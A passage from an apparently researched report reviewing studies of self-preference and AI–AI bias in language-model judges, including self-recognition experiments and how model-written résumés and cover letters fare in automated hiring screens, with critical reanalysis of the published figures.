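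The extra leniency may come from judges repeating their own mistakes. A quarter of the outputs also covers a wide range of predictability, and the judges' own programs may be the most predictable in it. The medical answers are more like a career summary than the programs are, but these nine judges showed little self-preference on them, with overall ratios between 0.71 and 1.16, so there is little to explain.

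Length mattered more than perplexity. Across all twelve judges, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. This fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that uncertainty can look like self-preference.

### Recognising its own text

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They showed a model two summaries of a news article and asked which one it had written. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when the other was by a person or one of two other models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better than chance overall, but Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of either GPT model. When shown only one summary, GPT-4 was the only model with any real accuracy, and it almost always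 answered that it had not written the summary, even when it had.

The researchers then changed how well the models recognised their own text. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles, and this raised their accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose with recognition, roughly in a straight line, and training on one collection of news articles carried over to the other. Better writing doesn't explain the rise in self-preference, because judges slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before the training.

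The correlation between self-recognition and self-preference is the best evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but Panickssery and colleagues say it isn't proof. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fit the same trend line. The researchers take this as a sign that the training itself didn't distort the result, but it could also mean that something other than recognition affects both measures.

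Greater confidence is one possible explanation for higher scores on both recognition and preference. The researchers measured both by the probability that a model gives to its own summary, and the training made the models' answers more extreme in general. A model that already leans slightly towards its own text on both questions will score higher on both if it just becomes more confident. The training may also have taught the model a habit of picking its own summary from a pair, which it may keep doing when the question changes to which summary is better.

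Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found a different problem with recognition tests. They based their test on the security questions banks use to check a customer's identity. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves, such as a request to invent an entity with three unusual powers. All ten then answered the questions, and each had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

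When Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers, some were right well over half the time and others well under half. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, which looks like recognition. But GPT-3.5 mistook Opus's answer for its own 70% of the time. Weaker models generally picked the stronger models' answers, and the models roughly agreed about which answers to pick. The pattern stayed much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred, so models asked to find their own answer seem mostly to pick the best one.

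The two rates for Opus and GPT-3.5 add up to 118%, which is consistent with some real recognition. But the sum would also exceed 100% if GPT-3.5 had the same preferences as Opus and applied them less consistently. Models reached more than 90% accuracy on a few questions, often because an answer had a telltale opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

This also casts doubt on the correlation Panickssery and colleagues found. If a model answers "which did you write?" by picking the better text, its recognition and preference scores will be correlated even if it can't recognise its own writing. That would also explain why weak models had trouble telling their own summaries from stronger models' summaries.

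More recent models did no better on a test with single texts. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 2,000 short texts and then judge whether they had written each one. A model that always answered no would have been right 90% of the time. Average accuracy fell from 82.1% for texts of about 100 words to 72.3% for texts of about 500.

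When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves for these texts, and one of them, GPT-4.1, did so every time. The models' written reasoning often associated good text with GPT and Claude, much as the models in the earlier study identified the best answers as their own.

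Some of these failures may reflect caution or outdated knowledge. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain, and in another that GPT-5 did not exist yet. The failures Bai and colleagues found don't rule out self-preference, because a judge can favour its own text without recognising it. But they make it less likely that judges usually identify their own text and then favour it.

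To compare recognition with judging errors in the same experiment, Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, then grouped the judges' own outputs by whether they recognised them. When judges recognised their own failing programs, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass them as to pass failing programs from unrelated models. When they did not, they were 0.72 times as likely. For medical answers, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78.

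The difference for programs is large, but the causation could run in either direction. A judge may be lenient because it recognises a program as its own, or it may attribute the program to itself because the program looks correct. Programs by other models that the judge wrongly attributes to itself would help settle this. If the judge is also lenient towards those, attributing a program to itself matters more than having written it. Even then, the program looking good could cause both the attribution and the leniency.

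### A taste learned in training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through further training, usually on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of competing answers. If raters at different companies like similar things, their chatbots may learn to write in a similar style and to favour it when judging text. The base model should favour that style less.

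Some evidence suggests that this further training matters for recognition. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) compared a Llama 3 chatbot with its base model. The base model could barely distinguish its own text or the chatbot's from human writing, while the chatbot could recognise its own. Among other cues, the chatbot correctly treated greater length as a sign that a text was its own, while the base model treated it as a sign of human writing. The researchers also found a direction in the chatbot's internal activity that they could adjust to make it claim or deny having written a text. Making such an adjustment while the model judges quality would test more directly than the fine-tuning experiment whether recognition causes self-preference.

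Models also seem to favour their own text more when they have been trained differently from each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations, and the resulting chatbots had self-preference scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The chatbots that Meta and Alibaba had made from those base models scored higher, although the paper gives their scores as 6.1 and 7.6 points in one place and 10.5 and 2.1 in another. The shared training probably made the two models' answers more alike, which left less difference between them for either judge to favour. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining bias comes from the original training on large collections of text.

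Reward models provide similar evidence. Developers build a reward model by training a language model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank answers by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when all were trained on the same preference data. Reward models trained on the preference data for Tulu, a family of open chatbots, also favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on other preference data did.

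These three studies concern recognition and a judge's preference for its own model or family. None of them tests whether training on ratings creates a preference for model-written text in general. One way to test this would be to give Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions to several base models and to the chatbots made from them. The shared-taste explanation predicts that only the chatbots would strongly favour the model-written versions. Nobody seems to have done this, and it may be difficult because base models are bad at following instructions such as "choose one of these products".

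The evidence for a shared taste is therefore mostly indirect. Davidson and colleagues found that models roughly agree on which models give the best answers. Laurito and colleagues found that judges preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, whichever company had built the judge. Self-preference also fell when researchers rewrote competing answers in a single style.

If models learned their preferences from people, they should prefer what people prefer, but the research assistants in the product experiment preferred the human descriptions. This is possibly because the people who rate chatbot answers mostly compare them with other chatbot answers. Their ratings may teach a model which of two chatbot answers is better without teaching it how either compares with a seller's own description. A model may also have learned to favour complete, orderly text from answers to questions,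 where it is usually an advantage, and apply the same preference to descriptions that are supposed to sell something.

People don't always prefer human writing either. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had online workers compare human texts with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the texts were unlabelled, the workers chose the model's version 51% of the time for rephrased encyclopedia introductions and persuasive texts, and 55% for news summaries. If the raters whose judgements are used to train models have similar tastes, training could give models a slight preference for model-written text. A slight preference would not easily explain the 89% that Laurito and colleagues found for GPT-4's product descriptions, unless training also makes it much more consistent.

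### Being told who wrote the text

The same workers changed their minds when the texts had authorship labels. Zhu and colleagues used correct labels in one version of the experiment and swapped them in another. The table shows how often workers chose the text that a person had really written.

| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
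| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive texts | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The workers favoured whichever text had the label "Human Generated". Without labels, they could not reliably identify the human text. They guessed wrong about half the time for two of the three kinds of text and 43% of the time for the summaries.

Models, like people, favour passages labelled as human-written. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which reports the experiment with Queneau's prose, found that this bias was stronger in models than in people. It also appeared in a second experiment, in which 14 models judged passages by 14 models. The same feature could count for or against a passage depending on its supposed author. The paper suggests that models learned the bias towards human authorship from human culture, partly through the preference ratings used in their training.

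Judges score text differently when it is labelled as their own than when it is labelled as another model's. Chae and colleagues labelled story elements only as "your own selection" or "another language model", so no company's reputation could affect the scores. Compared with their scores for unlabelled elements, six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels, though less under "own".

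The researchers repeated the test on 90 model-written research proposals that another model had rewritten in one style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points compared with the "another" label, and the novelty score by 0.24. But it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label did not simply make the judge score everything higher.

Chae and colleagues also use their results to argue against the perplexity explanation. Each model selected story elements in a characteristic way, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but without labels the judges showed no general self-preference. But perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and the models had chosen from sentences that someone else had written.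 The experiment removed most of what would make a model's own prose predictable, so it can't show how perplexity affects judgements of ordinary prose. The effect of labels doesn't contradict the perplexity explanation either, since a judge can respond to both labels and perplexity.

When labels give real model names, a judge's preference could reflect a model's reputation as well as whether the text is the judge's own. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts written by all three. Without labels, the models chose their own posts 50%, 45.3% and 46.7% of the time. These shares add up to 142%, so at least one of the models favoured itself.

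With correct labels, Claude's preference for its own posts rose to 60%, and the other two judges also preferred Claude's posts. ChatGPT's preference for its own fell to 44.7%. When Saraf and colleagues labelled Claude's posts as Gemini's, their score dropped from 60% to 18.5%. A judge's preference for its own text would not by itself explain such a heavy penalty for the name Gemini. The result fits the ranking that Bai and colleagues found, in which models associate quality with GPT and Claude.

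The words "me" and "you" may be enough to produce some of these effects. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used word-association tasks and found that models linked themselves with positive words. When the tasks used a model's name, the effect was large only if the instructions had told the model its identity, but when they used the word "me", the effect appeared without such instructions. The tasks didn't involve judging text, but the results make it plausible that the phrase "your own selection" raises a score by itself.

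Panickssery and colleagues had also tried labels in 2024, with less consistent results. When they swapped the labels on one of their two collections of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either.

### Own text and model text in general

Self-recognition can't explain why a judge chooses another model's product description over a person's, unless the judge mistakes the other model's text for its own. Labels can't explain it either, because the judges in Laurito and colleagues' study weren't shown any.

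A taste learned in training best explains this preference. It accounts for the agreement between judges from different companies, and it doesn't require them to identify the author. But this explanation is still more plausible than tested, because the comparison between base models and chatbots is missing.

Predictable wording is the best-supported explanation for a judge's preference for its own text, at least among small models from 2023. Recognising the text as its own may strengthen the preference, especially where the text has obvious marks of its author. In factual tasks and programming, a judge can also favour its own text because it repeats the mistakes it made when writing. The preference often extends to related models, which recognition alone wouldn't predict. In programming tests by Pombal and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B was 6 times as likely to pass its own failing programs as those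 of unrelated models, and 9 times as likely to pass those of GPT-5, the other OpenAI model in the study.

Predictability could still explain part of the general preference for model-written text. If it explained all of it, judges should favour their own product descriptions most, because they find those the most predictable. In Laurito and colleagues' data, the extra preference for a judge's own descriptions was only 1.3 points. Predictability could account for both this small difference and the much larger AI–AI bias only if judges find other models' descriptions almost as predictable as their own, and human ones much less so.

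Researchers could check this on the existing texts, since Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B all have downloadable weights. For each of these judges, they could calculate how predictable every human and model description is, including the judge's own, then look only at pairs in which the human description is at least as predictable as the model's. If the judges still choose the model's description in those pairs, predictable wording is not the reason.

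## What happens when a model screens résumés it helped to write?

When large models had to choose between a career summary they had written and one the applicant had written, they nearly always chose their own. Xu and colleagues tested nine models, and the six strongest preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points, even after controls for measurable features of the text. But the experiment can't show whether the models favour their own writing in particular or any model's writing, and some of the gap may exist because the model-written summaries contained more facts.

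These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper. The first version, from August 2025, gave a range of 68% to 88%, and a conference abstract Xu and colleagues published that October gave 68% to 92%.

### How the experiment worked

The résumés came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, and covered 24 occupations. Xu and colleagues kept the 2,245 that had a usable executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. They removed this summary, gave the rest of the résumé to a model and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They left the lists of jobs, degrees and skills alone, so that no model could invent a qualification there.

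Nine models wrote summaries: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo), three Llama models, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged its own summaries against the human ones, and three of them also judged their own against each other's. The judge saw only the two summaries, with instructions to answer A or B for the candidate who was stronger on relevance, skills and experience. The instructions didn't name a job. The order of the summaries was random, but the judge saw each pair only once, so the results can't show how many verdicts would have changed if the order had been reversed.

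One of the published examples shows a weakness in this design. The applicant had written about wanting a customer service job, being friendly and outgoing, and knowing how to fix network problems. GPT-4o's summary mentioned a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. GPT-4o took these facts from the rest of the résumé, which the judge never saw. A recruiter who saw only these two summaries would have good reason to pick GPT-4o's, because it lists qualifications that the applicant's own summary leaves out.

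### What a gap of 82% means

The gap is again how often the judge picks its own summary minus how often it picks the human one. The last column of the table converts the adjusted gap back into choices.

| Judge | Gap before controls | Gap after controls | Own summary chosen in 100 pairs, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 81.9% | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3% | 78.9% | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.9% | 78.0% | 89 |
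| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5% | 71.6% | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 67.9% | 84 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0% | 66.9% | 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 28.0% | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1% | 11.6% | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2% | −1.4% | 49 |

GPT-4o's 82% therefore means that, out of every 100 choices, it picked its own summary 91 times and the applicant's 9 times. The figure could easily be misread as GPT-4o choosing its own summary 82% of the time, which would be a gap of only 64 percentage points. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), a news release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Xu's university, makes this misreading more likely by calling the figures "self-preference rates".

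Xu and colleagues observe that the preference grows with model size. This may partly reflect competence, since a model that can barely tell two summaries apart will also choose between them about evenly.

The adjusted figures are less reliable than they look. Before controls, GPT-4o chose the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, so the estimate of how it would choose between texts with equal features depends on very few such choices.

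The adjusted figures also follow the unadjusted ones suspiciously closely. Before controls, GPT-4o picked its own summary more than 80 times for each time it picked the human one, and after controls about 10 times. The odds fell from 3.7 to 1.8 for Mistral 7B and from 1.7 to 1.3 for Llama 3.2 3B. For all nine judges, the adjusted odds are close to the square root of the original odds. Such a uniform pattern is suspicious because real differences in quality would probably explain more of the preference for some judges than for others.

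This pattern would appear if the regression software had coded authorship as −1 or 1, while the formula for the gap is meant for 0 or 1. In that case the controls would have changed little, and GPT-4o's adjusted gap would be about 98%. The paper describes authorship as a 0-or-1 variable, so this explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat 82% as the part of the preference that remains after accounting for quality.

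### When the model only polishes the summary

Xu and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that mostly solves the problem of missing facts. They gave each model the applicant's own summary and asked it to improve the wording without adding, removing or exaggerating anything. This is closer to how many applicants use a chatbot.

The large models still preferred their own versions. Before controls, the gap was 93% for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% for DeepSeek-V3 and 79% for GPT-4o. This means GPT-4o chose its own version in about 90 of 100 pairs, down from 99 when it wrote the summary from scratch. Extra facts may explain that drop, but they can't explain most of the preference.

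The models didn't follow the instructions perfectly. One applicant claimed to be able to establish rapport with clients, and a small Llama model expanded this into long-term relationships that support business objectives. But the additions in the published examples are mostly padding like this, with no new qualifications.

Polishing can also make a summary better. The applicant who could fix network problems had written "very a nalytical", and correcting that typing error improves the summary. Finding out how much of the preference is deserved would require human readers.

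### What the human readers add

Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to judge the summaries written from scratch. Three people worked on each comparison and read 30 pairs each, so each comparison has at most 90 human verdicts. The readers rated both summaries in each pair for qualities such as clarity and conciseness, then picked the better one.

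According to the paper, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own summaries even when the readers had preferred the human one. That is evidence of bias, but the paper doesn't report how many such pairs there were, or how often the readers preferred the model's version. We therefore can't calculate how much more often the models preferred model-written text than the human readers did, which is how Laurito and colleagues measured AI–AI bias.

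The readers also answered a different question from the judges. They had a link to the applicant's résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the judges chose the stronger candidate without seeing a résumé. If the link led to the unaltered résumé, as the instructions suggest, readers could also see the human summary there, and a careful reader could have worked out which summary a person had written.

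### The judge's own summary or any model's?

In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, each judge compared the applicant's summary only with one the judge had written, never with another model's, so the experiment can't separate self-preference from AI–AI bias.

The comparisons between models provide some indirect evidence. The table shows how often each judge picked its own summary, before controls. If only quality mattered, the two judges' rates in each pair would add up to 100%.

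| Task and pair of models | First model picks its own | Second model picks its own | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New summaries: DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 63.8% | 30.5% | 94.3% |
| New summaries: DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3% | 46.6% | 130.9% |
| New summaries: GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 50.8% | 123.3% |
| Polished summaries: DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 76.2% | 25.7% | 101.9% |
| Polished summaries: DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 64.5% | 50.8% | 115.3% |
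| Polished summaries: GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 25.2% | 80.2% | 105.4% |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's new summaries over its own in about 70 of 100 pairs, while DeepSeek-V3 chose them in only 64. With polished summaries, GPT-4o chose either rival's version over its own about three times out of four.

The two sums well above 120% aren't clear evidence of self-preference, because both involve Llama 3.3 70B, which split its choices almost evenly in those comparisons. A judge that often chooses by position, or can't tell the two texts apart, will pick its own text about half the time, and that alone can push the sum above 100%. For polished summaries, the sums are closer to 100%.

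With controls for text features, only DeepSeek-V3 still showed a modest self-preference. For new summaries, its gap was 12.0% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's gap was −17.9% against DeepSeek-V3 and close to zero against Llama. Llama's gaps were close to zero against both other models.

The result changes when the human readers' verdicts replace the text features. Llama 3.3 70B then has a gap of 12.9% against GPT-4o, and the other two judges have no significant self-preference. The paper gives Llama's figure a 95% interval of 12.4% to 13.4%, which can't be right with at most 90 verdicts. The margin of error should be around 20 points or more in each direction, so the result is compatible with no self-preference.

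GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to the applicants', but it preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Most of its preference over human writing is therefore probably for model-written summaries in general, or for the facts they contain, rather than for its own text. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges implicitly recognise their own text, and note that the bias shrank when judges were told to ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. But that instruction could equally have weakened a general preference for model text.

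Xu and colleagues warn that applicants may gain by using the same model as the employer. But in the study, an applicant judged by GPT-4o would have done better with a summary by DeepSeek-V3 than with one by GPT-4o.

### The shortlisting simulation

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. In each run, they drew five applicants and pooled their human-written summaries with the judge's own version of each. The judge, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, then picked four of the ten summaries for interview, in order of preference. An unbiased judge would have picked two human-written summaries and two of its own on average.

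The paper reports that applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. But the chart behind these numbers is labelled "AI% − Human%", so they are differences between two percentages. Those percentages could be shares of the four interview places or of the five summaries of each kind, and the label doesn't show which.

| Published advantage | Average shortlist, if shares of the four places | Average shortlist, if shares of the five summaries of each kind |
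|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.5 model-written, 1.5 human | 2.6 model-written, 1.4 human |
| 60% | 3.2 model-written, 0.8 human | 3.5 model-written, 0.5 human |

On the first reading, a 60% advantage means that a model-written summary was four times as likely as a human one to get an interview. On the second, it was seven times as likely. The phrase "60% more likely" usually means only 1.6 times as likely, which is roughly what the lowest figure, 23%, amounts to.

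The advantage was largest for sales and accounting and smallest for the automobile trade and agriculture. Xu and colleagues say human writers were most disadvantaged in business-related fields, although consultants had the third-smallest gap in the chart. According to the university's release, standardised business language may make model-written résumés fit the judges' criteria better, but the study didn't test this.

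The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the pool contained two versions of every applicant. A judge that noticed the duplication might pick only one version of each person, to avoid wasting an interview. With even a tiny preference for model-written text, it could then fill all four places with model-written summaries. A judge that had the same preference but ignored the duplication would often pick both versions of the two best applicants, and would look unbiased. The size of the advantage therefore depends partly on how the judge handled duplicates, which employers rarely encounter.

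The pool also contained no summaries by other models, so the simulation can't show that applicants gain by using the employer's model rather than a different one. Both the paper and the release still describe the advantage as going to people who use the same model as the employer.

### How close is this to real screening?

An employer's system would normally read the whole résumé. Both versions of the Ohio State applicant's résumé would then show the same degree and languages, and the summary would be only a small part of the evidence. This would probably reduce the preference, perhaps by a lot.

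The missing job description could affect the results in either direction. A judge given a description of a bookkeeping job can look for bookkeeping experience and put less weight on the prose. But an applicant can also have a chatbot tailor the summary to the same description, which could increase the advantage of using one.

The human summaries also varied widely in length, from 3 words to 1,216. A quarter had 32 words or fewer, while the models were told to write between 30 and 80. Some applicants may have put little effort into this part of the résumé. A better test of bias against human writing would include summaries by professional résumé writers.

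### How much does any rewording change the outcome?

A screening model may be sensitive to presentation whether or not a model wrote the text. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some qualified, some borderline and some underqualified. They wrote each résumé in five ways: as plain bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, with AI-style polish, and with layout errors typical of file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts.

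Chen and Xiao had six small open models score each résumé separately against the job requirements, then used the scores to rank the two candidates in each pair. Llama 3.1 8B scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs. Switching both résumés from plain bullet points to another style changed its ranking 29.6% of the time. For Mistral 7B, the corresponding figures were 64.4% and 41.4%. Across the six models, the rate of change ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

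The paper calls these changes reversals, but its formula also counts a tie that becomes a narrow lead, or a narrow lead that becomes a tie. So the rate at which one candidate overtook the other may be lower.

In a breakdown for Qwen2.5 7B, layout errors altered 47.2% of verdicts, AI-style polish 40.4% and padding 25.2%. Both candidates received the same treatment, so these figures measure how unstable the judge is, not whether polish helps the person who uses it. Instability alone can't explain why Xu and colleagues' judges moved consistently in one direction. But instability of this size suggests that, at least with small models, wording can affect who gets an interview even when the judge sees a full résumé and the job requirements.

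In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models and let them choose neither candidate. They had models write résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job descriptions, then added or removed one to three qualifications. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one 83% of the time on résumés written by Claude and 90% on résumés written by Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B did so 44% and 50% of the time. When most models made mistakes, they usually refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate.

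Researchers could use résumés like these to measure how strong the preference for model-written text is. They would count how many extra qualifications a human-written résumé needs before the judge picks it over a model-written one.

Castleman and colleagues also paired résumés that listed the same qualifications in different words, and added names or awards that suggested the candidate's race and gender. The correct answer was to choose neither. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose neither in 99% of cases, GPT-5 in 98%, GPT-4o-mini in 72% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%.

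Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both this study and the one by Xu and colleagues. When it had to choose, it picked its own summary over the applicant's in about 98 of 100 pairs. When it could decline, it declined in 96 of 100 pairs of equally qualified software engineers. The comparison is imperfect because models had written both résumés in the second test, and Llama often declined even when one candidate was better. Still, much of its near-unanimous preference for its own summaries may be a slight preference exaggerated by the forced choice.

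## What happens when every applicant writes with a model?

If every applicant uses a language model, AI–AI bias gives none of them an advantage. The choice of model can still matter, though in the largest experiment on this question it mattered much less once the judge also saw the applicant's CV. A bigger problem may be that employers can no longer learn much about applicants from a well-written application.

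### Eleven writers and nine judges

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates. They used ten real job advertisements, for posts from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and fifty real CVs for each. To choose the CVs, they ranked them by cosine similarity to the advertisement. This score is calculated from lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and it is near 1 when their content is similar. The 25 closest CVs served as the strong candidates, and 25 from the middle of the ranking as the weaker ones.

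Nine of the writer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, run on their developers' servers. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop. All eleven were instructed to write 350 to 400 words and not to invent qualifications.

The nine larger models then judged the candidates, scoring each application from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together, four times in each condition. That makes 18,000 evaluations of CVs alone (500 candidates × 9 judges × 4) and 198,000 in each of the other two conditions (5,500 letters × 9 × 4), or 414,000 in total.

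Scoring avoids the forced choice in Xu and colleagues' experiment because a judge can give two letters the same mark. It may also suit the task better. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and that the results of comparing résumés depended on their order.

Each candidate had eleven letters, so Pagan and colleagues could take the score a judge gave each letter and subtract that judge's average score for the candidate. The difference doesn't depend on how good the candidate is or how high the judge tends to score. The table shows the average difference when judges saw only the letter, and how often each writer's letter beat another writer's when judges also saw the CV. The second figure excludes judges' scores for their own letters.

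| Writer model | Gap in points, letter alone | Head-to-head wins, letter and CV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.45 | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.12 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.19 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | −0.26 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.53 | 36% |

When judges saw only the letter, letters by the best writer model scored 0.98 points higher than letters by the worst. Strong candidates scored 1.89 points higher than weaker ones in the same condition, so the choice of model mattered about half as much as the strength of the candidate.

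When the judges could see the CV, the largest average gap fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. The order of the writers also changed, with GPT-4o-mini dropping from +0.44 to −0.05 and its successor GPT-5-mini rising from −0.12 to +0.12. The judges agreed less about the writers, as the average correlation between two judges' rankings of the eleven letters fell from 0.63 to 0.27. They still agreed closely about the candidates, so the CV seems to have determined most of each score and the letter to have mattered less.

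The two small models stayed at the bottom in both conditions. Pagan and colleagues see this as a new kind of unfairness, which they call technological stratification, because applicants who can't pay for a hosted model have to run a small one themselves. But these applicants can use the free version of a commercial chatbot, which is easier than running a model on a laptop. The experiment also can't separate the effect of size from that of cost, since both free models had about eight billion parameters.

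Applicants with little experience on their CV probably have more to lose from a poor letter. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, reports in *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* that graduate and early-career jobs are one of the two main areas where employers use automated tools. Applicants for these jobs may have little experience to list, so Pagan and colleagues' results with the full CV may understate the effect of the writer model.

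### The judges' own letters

When given both documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average score it gave the same candidates. The gap was 0.19 points for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures overstate self-preference for the first three models, because the other judges also rated their letters highly. The nine judges together gave DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters an average gap of +0.10, and those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash +0.12 each. DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters by about 0.14 points more than the other eight judges did, GPT-5-mini by 0.08 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.02. The figures probably understate self-preference for Claude Haiku 4.5. It rated its own letters as average, but they won only 47% of comparisons judged by other models, so it may have favoured them slightly.

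A premium of 0.14 on a ten-point scale is small, and so are the other effects in this condition. When every applicant uses a model, using the same one as the employer therefore seems to bring little advantage if the employer reads the whole application.

Which model wrote a letter affected some judges' rankings much more than others'. Pagan and colleagues ranked the eleven letters for each candidate and measured how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. When the judges could see the CV, the distance averaged about 0.6 places for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked GPT-5's letters 2.0 places above the middle and those of DeepSeek-R1-8B, from its own developer, 2.1 places below. This doesn't look like same-family preference.

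Gemini 3.5 Flash had been the most sensitive judge when given only the cover letter. An employer therefore can't use a test on cover letters to predict how a judge will behave with full applications.

### How many candidates lose their place?

To see whether such small gaps affect shortlists, Pagan and colleagues simulated an employer who shortlists the top 25 of 50 applicants. The judge first ranked everyone by CV alone. The top 25 then received letters written by one model, and the bottom 25 received letters written by another. The judge scored the applications again with the letters included, and the researchers counted how many of the original top 25 had fallen out of the top half.

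Some applicants drop out even when everyone uses the same writer model, because scores vary from run to run and each letter emphasises different things. This baseline dropout rate averaged 8.2%, or about two of the 25. The researchers subtracted it to isolate the effect of using different models.

In the worst pairing, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the stronger candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker candidates' letters. Averaged over the nine judges, displacement was then 7.3 percentage points above the baseline, or 1.8 of the original 25 candidates. Roughly four of the 25 lost their place in total, about half of them because of the writer model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the excess over the baseline reached 12.8 points in the worst pairings, or 3.2 candidates.

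This is close to the most harm the choice of model could do in this experiment, because real applicants don't divide so neatly that all the better ones use the weakest model. The displaced candidates were probably just above the cut and their replacements just below it, so the employer may lose little. The displaced candidates still lose an interview, and they have no way of knowing why.

The "strong" candidates were also not especially strong. They averaged 4.2 out of 10 on their CVs alone, and the judges' instructions defined 4 to 6 as a relevant background without enough specific experience. No candidate had applied for the job. An outstanding applicant would presumably be harder to outrank.

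Pagan and colleagues call their displacement figures "almost certainly lower bounds", because people who write without a model should fare even worse. They base this on experiments by Laurito and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, but neither experiment showed the judge a full CV. In Pagan and colleagues' data, including the CV removed about three quarters of the largest writer advantage. It might similarly reduce the advantage of model text over human text, but they couldn't test this because their experiment included no letters written by people.

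### What the judges reward

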